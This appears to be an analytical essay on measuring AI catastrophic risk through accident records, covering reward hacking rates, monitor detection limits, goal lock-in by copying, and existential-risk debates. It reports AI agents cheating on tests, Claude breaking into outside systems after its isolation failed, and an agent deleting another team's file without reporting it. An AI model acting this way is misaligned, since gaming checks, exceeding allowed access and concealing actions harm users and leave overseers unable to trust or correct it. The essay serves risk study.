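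Builders could run copies in isolation and study how they fail, provided the isolation holds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which isolation failed. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems.

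Copies are also less independent when they can see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to test whether cheating spreads among them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose three such agents check a result and the majority decides. If each cheats independently 2% of the time, the majority cheats in about 0.12% of cases. If one agent's cheating raises the chance for each of the others to 44%, the majority cheats in about 4% of cases, twice as often as a single agent working alone. Catching a cheat doesn't fully stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. Keeping the copies apart would stop cheating from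 spreading between them, but it wouldn't remove a flaw they all had from the start.

Precursors are more promising, because minor misbehaviour by AI agents is common enough to count. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) grades incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. Nuclear analysts can score how close an event came to core damage, because they know which pumps and generators could still have prevented it. AI researchers have no agreed diagram of the steps from a cheating agent to a catastrophe.

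Self-inspection looks weak on present evidence. AISI caught five leading models cheating in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when testers asked afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This may catch reasoning errors, but a model with a hidden flaw could overlook that flaw. Companies also miss their own mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic had not noticed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

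### Preserving a goal by copying it

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes a strong case that an institution built from advanced AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless something outside it intervened. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their successors have different ideas. An AI institution could avoid this source of drift because computers can copy files exactly and use error correction to repair copies that decay.

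Suppose ten sites each hold a copy of the safeguard's goals, and each copy has a 1% chance of decaying in a given year. A checksum, which is a short number calculated from the file, shows which copies have changed, and intact copies replace them at the end of the year. The goals disappear only if all ten copies decay in the same year. If they decay independently, the chance of that is

0.01^10 = 10^−20

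per year, or about 1 in 100 billion over a billion years. An eleventh site would make the chance another hundred times smaller.

This is a good answer to the objection that no long accident record shows six halvings. Industries had to find and fix their faults one by one, whereas each extra site here provides more than six halvings without requiring anyone to learn anything new.

The calculation fails if one cause can destroy every copy. If a war or a faulty update did that once in a million years on average, the yearly hazard would be about 1 in a million, however many copies there were. Accident records give reason to worry about such shared causes. A single cause disabled Fukushima's backup generators, and another disabled AT&T's telephone switches.

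Most accident records exclude attacks, but an attacker would look for the safeguard's weakest point and could try again after failing. The records also contain no evidence about cosmic hazards such as asteroid impacts and exploding stars, which could destroy even a faultless safeguard.

Accident records also cannot show whether preserving a file would preserve an AI's behaviour. If an AI's goals were in a separate file, it could learn freely while the file stayed the same. In today's models, goals and knowledge are mixed in the same billions of numbers, so learning something new might change what the system pursues. Freezing the whole system would avoid this, but a frozen system might not cope with threats its builders never imagined. An unaltered original could check the decisions of its more knowledgeable successors, as in MacAskill's scenario, if it could still understand them. However,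 any mistake in the original would remain.

### Whether the total risk can fall and stay low

Ord thinks humanity can reach a lasting state of low risk. *The Precipice* puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, nearly all of it from human activity, so people could remove most of it by acting differently. Much of the danger may also be limited to a transition, such as building the first very powerful AI systems. Humanity's hazard rate could drop steeply after that transition, as a flight's does once it reaches cruising altitude, without following any industry's learning curve.

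The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough and stay low. If it stayed at 20% per century forever, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. A safeguard that removed all of the risk for this century and then stopped working would raise that average only to five.

Reducing the risk becomes overwhelmingly valuable if the present danger is a short phase. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper describes a dangerous period of fewer than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1% per century, with each century more valuable than the last. Thorstad considers three arguments for expecting this and finds none of them convincing. Risks rarely start high, fall to almost nothing and never rise again. Smallpox deaths have followed this pattern so far, but the last one was as recent as 1978.

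A risk of 1% per century is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Large dams more than five years old fail less often than that, at 1 in 18,000 a year, so engineers can achieve risks this low. But the dam figure comes from less than two decades of data, and humanity faces many hazards at once. Even 1% per century is about 1,000 times too high for a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

Ord's side doesn't need to show that the risk will probably fall this far. If there is a 10% chance that it will fall and stay extremely low, there is nearly a 10% chance of a very long future, even if the future would otherwise certainly be short. Thorstad's doubts are a good reason to lower that probability, but accident records can't justify setting it to zero.

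### What today's AI figures measure

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

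Gray Swan's 0.8% is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, so it can't be compared directly with a target of 1 in 10 million a year for irrecoverable failures. An agent that cheated at that rate and did 1,000 similar tasks a year would cheat about eight times, but an agent can cheat many times without causing a catastrophe.

Converting an agent's average cheating rate across test scenarios into a yearly rate requires knowing how often each scenario comes up in real use. An average of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheats 20% of the time in one and never in the other 24. How often it cheated in practice would then depend almost entirely on how often it met that one scenario.

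The tracker also compares different models at about the same time, so the range from 62.8% to 0.8% is not a decline over time. Of two Google models that Gray Swan reported on in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

METR's review of Anthropic includes a judgement about catastrophic risk, which is closer to what a safeguard needs, but it gives no rate. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk probably was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. They did not think the report's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment.

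The "low" risk in Anthropic's assessment is not an accident rate calculated by dividing failures by years. It rests mainly on the models' limited abilities. That reason would not apply to a permanent safeguard, which would have to be powerful enough to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic lists the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

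### The records an AI learning curve would need

Self-driving cars come closest to having a usable record. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. With crashes and miles for each year and software version, an analyst could fit a curve to the injury rate. Even this record is short for measuring deaths. At the average rate for American roads in 2025, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, so a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show that the cars were safer than average.

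Reports about AI agents usually lack any measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks the agents completed. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaviour from public posts and grades 121 of them as severe. Without a measure of exposure, we can't tell whether a rise in such reports reflects more misbehaviour, more users or more people willing to complain.

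Anthropic knows how many transcripts it searched for break-ins, but the rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth among transcripts the first search had missed. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included so much unrelated work. The first denominator is much better for estimating how often Claude breaks in when it has the chance.

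The chance of detecting a failure also has to stay the same, or analysts have to know how it changed. If a tool catches half of all cheating one year and 90% the next, the recorded rate rises by 80% even if models cheat just as often. NIST describes its counts of cheating as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model, and AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds. AISI tested its monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how much the monitor misses. Repeating that test every year would let analysts correct the trend for changes in detection.

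Developers replace AI models within months. An analyst would therefore have to treat each version as a cohort, as dam engineers do with dams from the same period, and give old and new versions the same tests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, which makes such comparisons fairer. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set a goal of starting to track unintended behaviour systematically in 2026. A record that began that year would take until 2036 to cover as much time as one full decade in Barnett's table.
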